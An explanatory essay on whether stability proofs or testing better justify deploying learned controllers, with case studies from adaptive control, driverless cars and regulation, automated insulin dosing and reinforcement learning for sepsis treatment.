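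In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated this controller on a machine with two additional lags between the action and the output. The lags die out roughly as e^(−15t), 15 times faster than the part the engineer modelled, so leaving them out looks reasonable. In the simple model, no negative feedback gain k₂ causes instability, however large it is. With the two lags, the machine becomes unstable when a fixed k₂ is below about −17.

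The table shows the results. A disturbance here is a signal added to the measured output, such as electrical hum.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles with an error, then becomes unstable |

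At 16.1 radians per second, the lags delay each correction by half a cycle, so it pushes in the wrong direction and makes the error larger. This caused instability even while the gains were well inside the range that would be safe for fixed gains.

With the slower disturbance, the same sine wave appears in both y and e, so their product contains its square, which is never negative. This product sets the rate at which k₂ changes, so k₂ drifts steadily in one direction until the machine becomes unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays this, and halving it makes the drift take about four times as long.

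Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The mathematics was correct, but the proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the machine's *relative degree*. In this example, the relative degree is the number of lags between the action and the output. Both assumptions were false for every real machine, because all real machines have some unmodelled lag and some disturbance.

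Researchers responded by changing the adjustment rules. A *dead zone* stops the adjustment when the error is small, *projection* keeps the gains within fixed limits, and *leakage* pulls them back towards a default. A limit of −10 on k₂ would have stopped the slow drift well before it reached −17. But it might not have helped at 16.1 radians per second, where the instability didn't depend on large gains. Vernade and colleagues add that leakage and projection can leave a permanent error.

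Engineers could not immediately use these repairs to determine how much model error a controller could tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, calls practically meaningful stability margins a long-standing open problem and proposes a solution for linear systems whose states a controller can measure.

### What control theorists conclude about reinforcement learning

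Control theorists who compare the two fields see this history as both a warning and a source of tools. The announcement of a Caltech talk describes six decades of results in adaptive control as a checklist for learning-based methods, including properties that researchers have shown are hopeless to pursue. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the repaired adjustment rules to regularisation in machine learning, which keeps a model's parameters from growing too large.

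Vernade and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is almost synonymous with searching for the best policy, whereas control engineers put stability first, partly because many designs that were optimal in theory turned out to be fragile. They also note that many adaptive controllers work without identifying the whole system, so a controller may need less exploration than building a complete model would. They suggest using reinforcement learning to plan a robot's movements and an adaptive controller at each joint to carry them out.

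Newer work suggests that neglected dynamics are also a problem for reinforcement learning. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a motor whose electrical part reacts so much faster than its mechanical part that designers usually ignore the electrical part. They report that methods that learn a policy without a model are more sensitive to neglected dynamics than expected, and that engineers have to give up a lot of performance to keep the system stable. They prefer to learn a model first, because an engineer can then check the stability margins before the controller runs on the machine.

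The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a system that is very stable when left alone but can become unstable under its optimal controller if the learned model slightly misestimates the actuator's strength. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that a policy that sees only part of the state can also have poor robustness margins, even when training finds the optimal policy.

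### Six assumptions to test

An engineer can check the model error bound by comparing the model's predictions with measurements that were not used to train it. If the model gives a 95% interval for each next state, about 500 of 10,000 measurements should fall outside their intervals. If the errors are independent, chance alone would rarely move that count outside 456 to 544. A count of 1,200 means the intervals are too narrow. They need to be about 26% wider if the errors follow a bell curve. In the one-variable example, where the growth factor was between 1.1 and 1.3, this would shrink the certified region from |x| < 3.33 to |x| < 3.07.

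The engineer should count misses separately for different parts of the region, because a correct total can hide a problem in one of them. If the system spends 9,500 steps near the target without a miss and 500 steps near the edge with a miss every time, the total is still the expected 500. Good 95% intervals also don't show that errors are as rare as a strong certificate requires, which is one reason the confidence constant mattered in the pendulum experiment. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 independent steps without a miss to support a limit of one miss in 10,000, while a single miss refutes a bound that is meant to hold in every case.

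Engineers can test a smoothness assumption by measuring the response at pairs of nearby states and dividing the difference in response by the distance between the states. A ratio above the stated Lipschitz constant disproves the assumption. A ratio that keeps growing as the states get closer suggests a jump. For instance, a jump of 0.5 gives a ratio of 5 at a distance of 0.1 and 50 at a distance of 0.01. The measurements should include places where jumps are likely, such as a foot touching the ground or a tyre reaching ice. On the X-15, slack in the control linkage meant that small commands had no effect, and the problem appeared only when engineers connected the real hardware to a simulator.

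*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability if the unmodelled part of the dynamics stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may reduce this error, but it may also be less smooth, which lowers the threshold. If the error falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while the threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.005, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the model is more accurate.

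*Full and accurate observation of the state.* If earlier measurements and actions improve the prediction of the next state, the state is missing something, such as the two lags in the Rohrs example. To check accuracy, the engineer can compare the estimated state with an independent instrument and inject sensor faults on purpose. A persistent disagreement is a warning sign. During Adams's flight, the aircraft's transmitted altitude and speed differed from the radar measurements from 10:31:07 onwards, and a ground controller noticed. Even a constant sensor error can matter, and *Physical AI* (2026) still lists sensor bias among the causes of drift in adaptive controllers.

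*Actuator limits.* Engineers should command steps of increasing size and measure how far and how fast the actuator moves, both under good conditions and with a weak battery or low hydraulic pressure. They should also test several commands at once, because pitch control and roll control each worked on the X-15 until both had to use the same control surfaces. When an actuator is at its speed limit, the log shows its position as a straight sloping line where the command was a curve.

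*Timing.* The test should measure the longest delay between a sensor reading and the actuator's movement, rather than the average, with the computer at full load. For a car at 20 metres per second, every tenth of a second beyond the delay assumed in the proof reduces the stopping margin by two metres. Delays that grow during a long run, or that coincide with difficult situations, are a warning sign. A run of ten thousand decisions with none late is still compatible with up to about 11 late decisions an hour, at ten decisions a second.

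To check that the running code matches the verified code, the engineer can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed network with that of the verified one, then feed the same recorded inputs to both programs and compare their actions. The comparison should include unit conversions, rounding and any filters between the network and the motor. An unexplained difference, or an update without a new certificate, is a reason to stop. If rounding is unavoidable, the proof can allow for it. In the one-variable example, an action error of up to 0.02 reduces the certified region from 3.33 to 3.27, and the system then returns only to a neighbourhood of the target.

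### Is a conditional proof worth more than extensive testing?

Supporters of proofs can point to the RAND calculation, which shows that no feasible number of trials will demonstrate a very low failure rate for a new policy. A proof covers a whole region at once, and it lets engineers quickly check several assumptions instead of trying to measure an event that is too rare. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for example, a death occurs about once every 92 million miles. A controller that makes ten predictions a second takes only 17 minutes to produce 10,000, which is enough to test the 95% intervals.

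Testing is useful because it also checks assumptions that nobody thought to write down. Engineers found the slack in the X-15's controls by connecting hardware, and Rohrs and colleagues used simulations to confirm that algorithms with correct proofs could fail. A certificate can also make people less cautious than a long list of test results would. According to Vernade and colleagues, control theorists expect formal certificates, while reinforcement learning researchers rely on benchmarks and on tasks too complex for classical methods.

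A proof and testing provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a proof's assumptions hold, and that the system never fails if they do but fails once in 1,000 trials if they don't. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the assumptions are false drops from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected failure rate is about six in a million. Without the proof, the same trials would only have ruled out failure rates above one in 1,000.

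But if false assumptions led to a failure only once in a million trials, the 3,000 trials would leave the 10% almost unchanged. The engineer would then have to test the assumptions directly. A conditional proof is better evidence than extensive testing when engineers can check its assumptions much faster than failures occur. If nobody can check them on the real machine, the proof describes only the model, and a long operating record with unchanged software is better evidence.

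## Making the case for a driverless car

Berkenkamp and colleagues argued for stability proofs using the example of a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road. Whether their argument applies to the cars that companies sell or operate depends first on where those cars explore.

### Where driving software explores

A driving network usually starts by imitating human drivers. A program feeds it recorded camera images and adjusts it until its output matches what the driver did. This is open-loop training, because the network's choices never affect the next image. Suppose a network steers two centimetres too far left at each step. Every recorded step starts from the driver's position, so in training the error never exceeds two centimetres. On a road, each error would add to the last, and the car would be a metre off course after 50 steps.

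Closed-loop training exposes such errors. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, a training framework the company introduced in 2026. The network drives a simulated car, and each choice changes its next input. A separate learned model controls the surrounding traffic, so the other cars react. AlpaGym supports GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes several random attempts at the same situation and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. If four attempts at a merge score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.5, and training favours the first two. These random attempts are a form of exploration, and running them in simulation avoids the risk of crashing a real car.

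NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 32 billion parameters. Developers can use it to train smaller networks that fit in a car, but a certificate for the large model would not cover the smaller ones.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, describes a similar process in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). Its software learns by reinforcement in a simulator, and Waymo tests each new version before installing it. Neither company describes a car that tries random actions on public roads.

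In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues let a real car explore while it learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. They added exploration noise to the car's commands and rewarded it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over, so the driver acted as both monitor and backup controller. The car learned the task in a handful of attempts, without a stability proof.

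The argument's first premise, that learning needs exploration, is therefore true of driving software, but it doesn't imply that the exploration has to happen in traffic. The remaining danger is that the policy, like any frozen policy, may meet situations on the road that the simulator got wrong or left out.

Installing new software is also a kind of experiment. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours of driving. On average, a test car that drives ten hours a day would take 27 years to encounter it, while a fleet of 3,000 such cars would take about three days. A company can limit this risk by trying the update first in cars with safety drivers, then in a few driverless cars, and by keeping the old version ready.

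### A safe region among other drivers

A large penalty for crashing looks like a simple way to make a learned policy safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explain why it works badly in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). If a manoeuvre causes a crash on one trip in a million, the penalty has to be a million just to lower the average reward by 1. The standard deviation of the reward is then about

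√(0.000001 × 1,000,000²) = 1,000

so it takes about 100 million trips to measure the average to within 0.1. They therefore let the program learn comfort and progress from rewards, and enforce safety with a separate rule.

That rule needs a safe region, but the braking set described earlier assumed a stationary obstacle. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the same three researchers point out that no car in traffic can be safe against everything other drivers might do. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. They chose the weaker goal that the automated car should never *cause* a crash. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), define what this means for following, changing lanes, giving way and driving where the view is blocked.

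For a car that follows another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds. The rear car can always brake at b or more, and the front car never brakes harder than c.

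Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 10.25 metres before braking and 36.75 metres while slowing from 21 metres per second to a stop, or 47 metres in all. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it travels 25 metres before it stops. The required gap is therefore 47 − 25 = 22 metres.

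The learned policy can take any action as long as the gap is larger than the minimum. Once the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car has to start braking within the response time. The formula already allows for the worst that can happen before braking starts, so the cars stop without touching. If every driver in a lane obeys the rule, no car runs into the one ahead, however long the queue.

Taking the front car's motion into account makes the region much more practical. At this speed, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,380 cars an hour with 47-metre gaps and about 2,670 with 22-metre gaps. But the smaller gap depends on more assumptions, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

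| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 22 metres |
| The front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 27 metres |
| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 36 metres |
| The front car hits a wall and stops dead | 47 metres |
| The rear car can only brake at 3 instead of 6 | 59 metres |

If the front car hits a wall when the rear car is 22 metres behind, the rear car hits the front car at about 62 km/h. Under RSS, the rear car would not be at fault, because the front car stopped faster than the formula allows for. RSS may assign responsibility fairly here, but it doesn't protect the passengers in such a crash.

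RSS also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead doesn't calculate a gap to it. The rules guarantee only invariance, not convergence. The stability that Berkenkamp and colleagues wanted is a property of the steering and speed controllers. An engineer could prove it with a Lyapunov function for a car that a gust has pushed sideways, but the proof wouldn't cover a lorry in the next lane.

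### Two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA combines two systems. An end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into a planned path, does most of the driving. A classical system of separate, more conventional programs runs in parallel and provides what NVIDIA calls redundancy and guardrails. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture. In the CLA, the software is a driver-assistance product, so a human has to watch the road and intervene if both systems fail.

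Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, outlined at the CES trade fair that month how control passes between the two. An evaluator assesses whether the end-to-end model can drive safely and with confidence in the current situation. If not, the classical system takes over. Neither the announcement nor Huang's talk gives the threshold for this decision, the time it takes, or the states from which the classical system can still recover.

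Those details determine whether the arrangement can support a proof. The Simplex argument requires the monitor to check that the backup could still recover *after* the proposed action. Testing the network's confidence doesn't establish this, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Even if its confidence correctly drops, the car may already be too close to an obstacle for the classical system to stop it.

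Redundancy also depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million obstacles. But if half of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as glare in the same camera, both miss about one obstacle in 20,000. An engineer therefore needs to know which sensors and software the two systems share before counting the second as a safeguard.

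Waymo's 2025 document also mentions a layer in the car that checks the paths the learned model generates. These designs suggest that manufacturers consider a learned driver insufficient on its own. They don't show that anyone has identified a region and proved that the second system always recovers from it.

### What the UN and Chinese rules require

The new United Nations rules and China's new standard both rely on documented arguments, audits and tests. Neither requires a mathematical proof that a car is stable or will return to a safe region.

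The UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, adopted two texts on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle before its sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for other countries too, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Each country decides through its own process how much of the global text to adopt, according to the American road safety regulator's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026).

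Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a formal notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected this to take about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

Under both texts, the manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, a set of audited procedures covering the car from design to retirement. It must also write a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must justify its trust in the simulator. After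 the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring it and report safety problems.

The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is close to the aim of RSS, but the draft gives no formula for it. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the minutes on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

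A manufacturer may still include a proof in its safety case. For the claim that a car will not run into the vehicle ahead, the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| With a gap of at least d, the car can stop in time | The RSS proof |
| The car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared | Brake tests with worn tyres, in the worst weather the car may drive in |
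| The car ahead can't brake harder than 8 | Measurements on vehicles that people actually drive |
| The sensors detect that car and measure the gap | Comparison with an independent instrument on recorded drives |
| The car responds within half a second | Timing logs with the computer at full load |

The proof supports only the first row, but it tells an assessor which measurements the claim depends on.

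The draft's flexibility has been criticised. It required an automated car to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that a safety case could become a documentation exercise unless an independent party evaluates it. A proof would help with the second problem because anyone with the right software can recheck it, but an assessor would still have to judge whether its assumptions are realistic.

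End-to-end networks make that judgement harder. In October 2026, Japan asked the group working on the next version of the UN rules to consider specific requirements for these networks. Its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, says investigators may be unable to see how such a network reached a decision or to reproduce the decision after an accident. A Dutch proposal from the same month would regulate AI through the manufacturer's procedures, without a new approval for every model update. That would suit companies that retrain often, whereas a mathematical certificate would have to be renewed after each update.

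China published its standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* says it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and becomes compulsory on 1 July 2027. It covers cars and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over when the system signals, and Level 4, where the system must drive without human help in the conditions it is designed for. Manufacturers must maintain safety procedures throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the March version, lists assessing the safety case and conformity tests among the ways to check compliance. In January, China's representative at the UN said that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more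 detailed provisions.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's operating record is the best evidence that a car can be safe without a published proof of stability. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

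If regulators had banned these cars until somebody proved them stable, and human drivers had made the same trips, more people would have been hurt. Those injuries count against requiring a proof before deployment. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, which are so rare that the RAND calculation required about the same distance, all driven with unchanged software. Waymo also made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it treats as comparable.

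On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars kept operating on city streets.

These incidents don't affect the 82% because nothing collided. A crash rate counts harm that has happened, and a car that drives into a closed lane does no harm until a worker or a machine is in it. Higher speeds make such a mistake more serious. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres from 25 miles per hour, but needs about 70 metres from 65 miles per hour. An average over all roads can also hide a problem on freeways if most of the driving was elsewhere.

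A proof based on RSS would not have prevented these incidents on its own, because a car can keep every required distance while driving through a closed lane. The proof can cover this hazard only if engineers include closed lanes among the forbidden states and the car can recognise one from cones, signs or a police car parked across the road. California responded by reducing the set of roads on which the cars may drive, which narrowed their operational design domain. This is a reasonable remedy when a system works well in one domain and nobody has yet shown that it handles the hazards of another.

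Authorities could detect such problems earlier if companies reported more than crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to publish the miles driven and to state in each report whether the car was outside its design domain and whether a remote operator was helping it. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two early warning signs, using recordings of ordinary driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision with a score of 0.832. The first score means that if we pick one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the distance correctly identifies which is the crash 88% of the time. Neither measure would have flagged a car that drove into an empty lane behind a row of cones, because there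 was no vehicle ahead.

The American regulator is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the proposed chapters include one on work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### When the fallback does the harm

An automated car that can't continue safely needs a fallback that brings it to what the UN rules call a *mitigated risk condition*. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system designed to hand over to a person has to reach this condition by itself if the person doesn't respond. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on how the manoeuvre should end. The UN text specifies when a car has to reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The guidance expects the car to be stationary with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond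 the next exit or in the nearest parking space.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how much this choice matters. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel published in January 2024. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The programmed response was to pull over, and the car dragged the pedestrian about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

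Under RSS, Cruise would probably not have been at fault for the first impact, because another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into its car's path. The second injury came from pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. In the terms used for backup controllers, pulling over is safe only in a certain region, and a state with a person under the car lies outside it. The software did not correctly estimate that part of the state. Even a valid proof that the car always reaches the kerb would not have prevented the injury.

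Testing would probably have missed the fault too. In its recall notice of November 2023, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove five million miles would have only a 5% to 39% chance of having one. An engineer is more likely to find such a fault by listing what a car might have hit and asking, for each case, what would happen if the car moved again.

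Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a crash like this one. But a general rule to stop and wait can also be dangerous. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 45 miles per hour. A car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on has clearly reached a minimal risk condition, an older term for the same idea, but the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already asked whether a car that stops in an active traffic lane has.

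After a collision, the car has to decide whether to stay or move before it knows if anyone is trapped. Suppose that staying in a city lane for ten minutes carries a one-in-1,000 risk of a serious second crash, and that dragging a trapped person would be as bad as that crash. Moving is then worse if the chance that someone is trapped exceeds one in 1,000. After an unexplained impact, few sensors could show that the chance is lower than that, so the car should normally stay put until a person has checked. On a fast road with poor visibility, the risk of staying might be one in 20, and the car would need much stronger evidence that someone is trapped to justify staying.

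The rules don't yet settle this. China's voluntary 2024 standard, translated in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), required a car to come to a standstill when it detected a collision, unless the manufacturer stated otherwise. The Cruise car did come to a standstill, and the dragging began when it moved off again. In a paper for the UN group's October 2026 meeting, Britain's list of open questions included how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risks and what the car must do afterwards.

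## Making the case for medical treatment

Doctors can't apply measurements from one patient to another as easily as a car company can apply one car's braking distance to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), advises makers of automated treatment devices to allow for differences between patients and for changes within one patient, for example from other drugs, the course of the disease or the time of day. Much exploration theory also assumes ergodicity, meaning that a system can eventually get from any state to any other. This is a bad model of a hospital, because nobody can reset a patient.

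### A dose that nobody can take back

Insulin lowers blood glucose over several hours. A pump can stop delivering it but can't remove what it has already delivered. Suppose a person's glucose is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 50 mg/dL. This second number is the person's insulin sensitivity. If a program explores by giving 1.5 units, the predicted result is

110 − 1.5 × 50 = 35 mg/dL

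For comparison, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) counts any reading below 40 as severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can cause seizures and death.

To keep glucose above 70, the dose must stay below (110 − 70)/50 = 0.8 units. If the person's sensitivity might be as high as 70, the limit falls to 40/70 = 0.57 units. An engineer who assumed a sensitivity of 50 and allowed 0.8 units could lower this person's glucose to 54. These figures are illustrative, leave out meals and exercise, and are not dosing advice.

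The delay also allows doses to add up before the body responds. Suppose the program gives 0.5 units, reads a glucose of 110 again ten minutes later, and gives another 0.5. Each dose passes the check on its own, but together they take glucose to 60, or to 40 if the sensitivity is 70. The state therefore has to include the insulin still active, just as the braking car's state had to include an order that had not yet taken effect. The FDA suggests limiting the total dose over time, including the part to which the body has not yet responded.

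Exploring with smaller doses is much safer. If the program gives 0.3 units instead of 0.8, glucose ends up 25 mg/dL higher than planned, and the program can give the rest later. Too little insulin over a long period is also dangerous, but there is usually time to correct it. Gaussian noise raises a dose as often as it lowers it, despite this difference in risk.

### Learned insulin dosing in simulators and in people

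Researchers continue to propose new dosing policies. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) aim to recommend insulin doses with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses diabetes as a test case for whether policies trained to be safe stay safe when conditions change.

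*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) simulated adults for 30 days of preparation and 14 days of testing each. It involved no real patients because insulin dosing is safety-critical. Every three minutes the program could choose a dose between 0 and 3.0 units, with a short waiting period after each dose. The study describes these doses as physiologically safe. But if each unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, three units lower it by 150, so without a meal the full dose is safe only when glucose starts above 220. A fixed maximum dose can't replace a safe region, because the safe dose depends on the person's state.

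*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Boltzmann exploration over six doses, the largest of which was 320 times the person's basal dose. For a pump that normally delivers one unit an hour in three-minute steps, that is 16 units at once, enough to lower glucose by 800 mg/dL if each unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The program trained for 2,000 episodes in each of five trials, which is acceptable only because the patients were simulated.

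An older design gave the learning program less direct control. In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016) presented a program that used each patient's measured glucose to adjust two settings, the daily basal rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. They warned that differences between patients may limit reinforcement learning in medicine, because the learning algorithm needs tuning for each person.

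There is less evidence from real patients, and much of it concerns AI other than reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomized trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods. For example, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a September 2026 review, describes a pilot trial that compared a neural network with model predictive control, an established method for insulin pumps. The network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time and the established method 87.5%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the established method, or about 27 and 26 minutes a day. The network needed a sixth of the computation. The review suggests that machine learning may soon make proven controllers more efficient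 but is less likely to replace them.

Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the physicians. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This met the trial's criterion that the AI be no more than six points worse.

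No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. Because the AI group had 75 patients, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 4% per five-day stay. A physician reviewed every recommendation before the patient received the dose, and Ying and colleagues describe the system as AI-based decision support. The trial is therefore evidence for supervised dose advice, not for a pump that learns by itself.

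*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a more direct test, a 2023 trial of a program that learned by trying doses on a model of patients instead of on real ones. The researchers compared its doses with physicians' decisions before using it to treat 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia. There was no control group, so hospital meals and closer attention may explain part of the improvement. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as about 17%.

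Other programs learn from records alone. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained its model on the records of 5,228 patients. The model's estimated reward was 1.29 higher than the clinicians' in internal tests, but only 0.39 higher on patients from an external dataset. Both figures are estimates of what would have happened if the patients had received other doses. Such estimates are the main evidence for learned sepsis treatment.

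### Learning sepsis treatment from records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Giving patients random doses would be unethical, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records without choosing any treatments itself. The argument's first premise is therefore false in its simple form, because doctors' differing decisions provide the variety that would otherwise come from exploration.

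The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. It learned to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors from intensive-care records. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

This result doesn't show that the recommended doses save lives. As Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explains, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. Suppose a drug reduces mortality by a fifth, and doctors give it mainly to patients who look very ill:

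| Patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Less ill | 90 of 900 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| All | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 368 of 1,000 (37%) |

If the records don't show which patients looked very ill, a program can use only the bottom row, and it learns to avoid a drug that helps everyone. This problem is called confounding, and more records of the same kind would only make the program more confident in its mistake.

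The AI Clinician also transferred badly to emergency departments, where the measurements its policy relies on were often not yet available. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarizes a study in which fewer than 1% of emergency department patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment.

Newer algorithms have the same difficulty with evaluation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lets its policy choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The policy could not be tested on live patients, so the study measured, among other things, how often it agreed with clinicians. A policy that copied every clinician's decision would agree perfectly without improving treatment, because any improvement requires deciding differently in some cases.

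*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that a policy can score well by imitating behaviour that had no therapeutic purpose. It calls clinical deployment "far from reality". Even the newest approach, which uses language models, relies on offline evaluation (*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, 2026).

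The 2025 OVISS study addressed the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine, the usual first one. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy typically started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors had typically waited until 0.37, and guidelines recommend starting between about 0.25 and 0.50.

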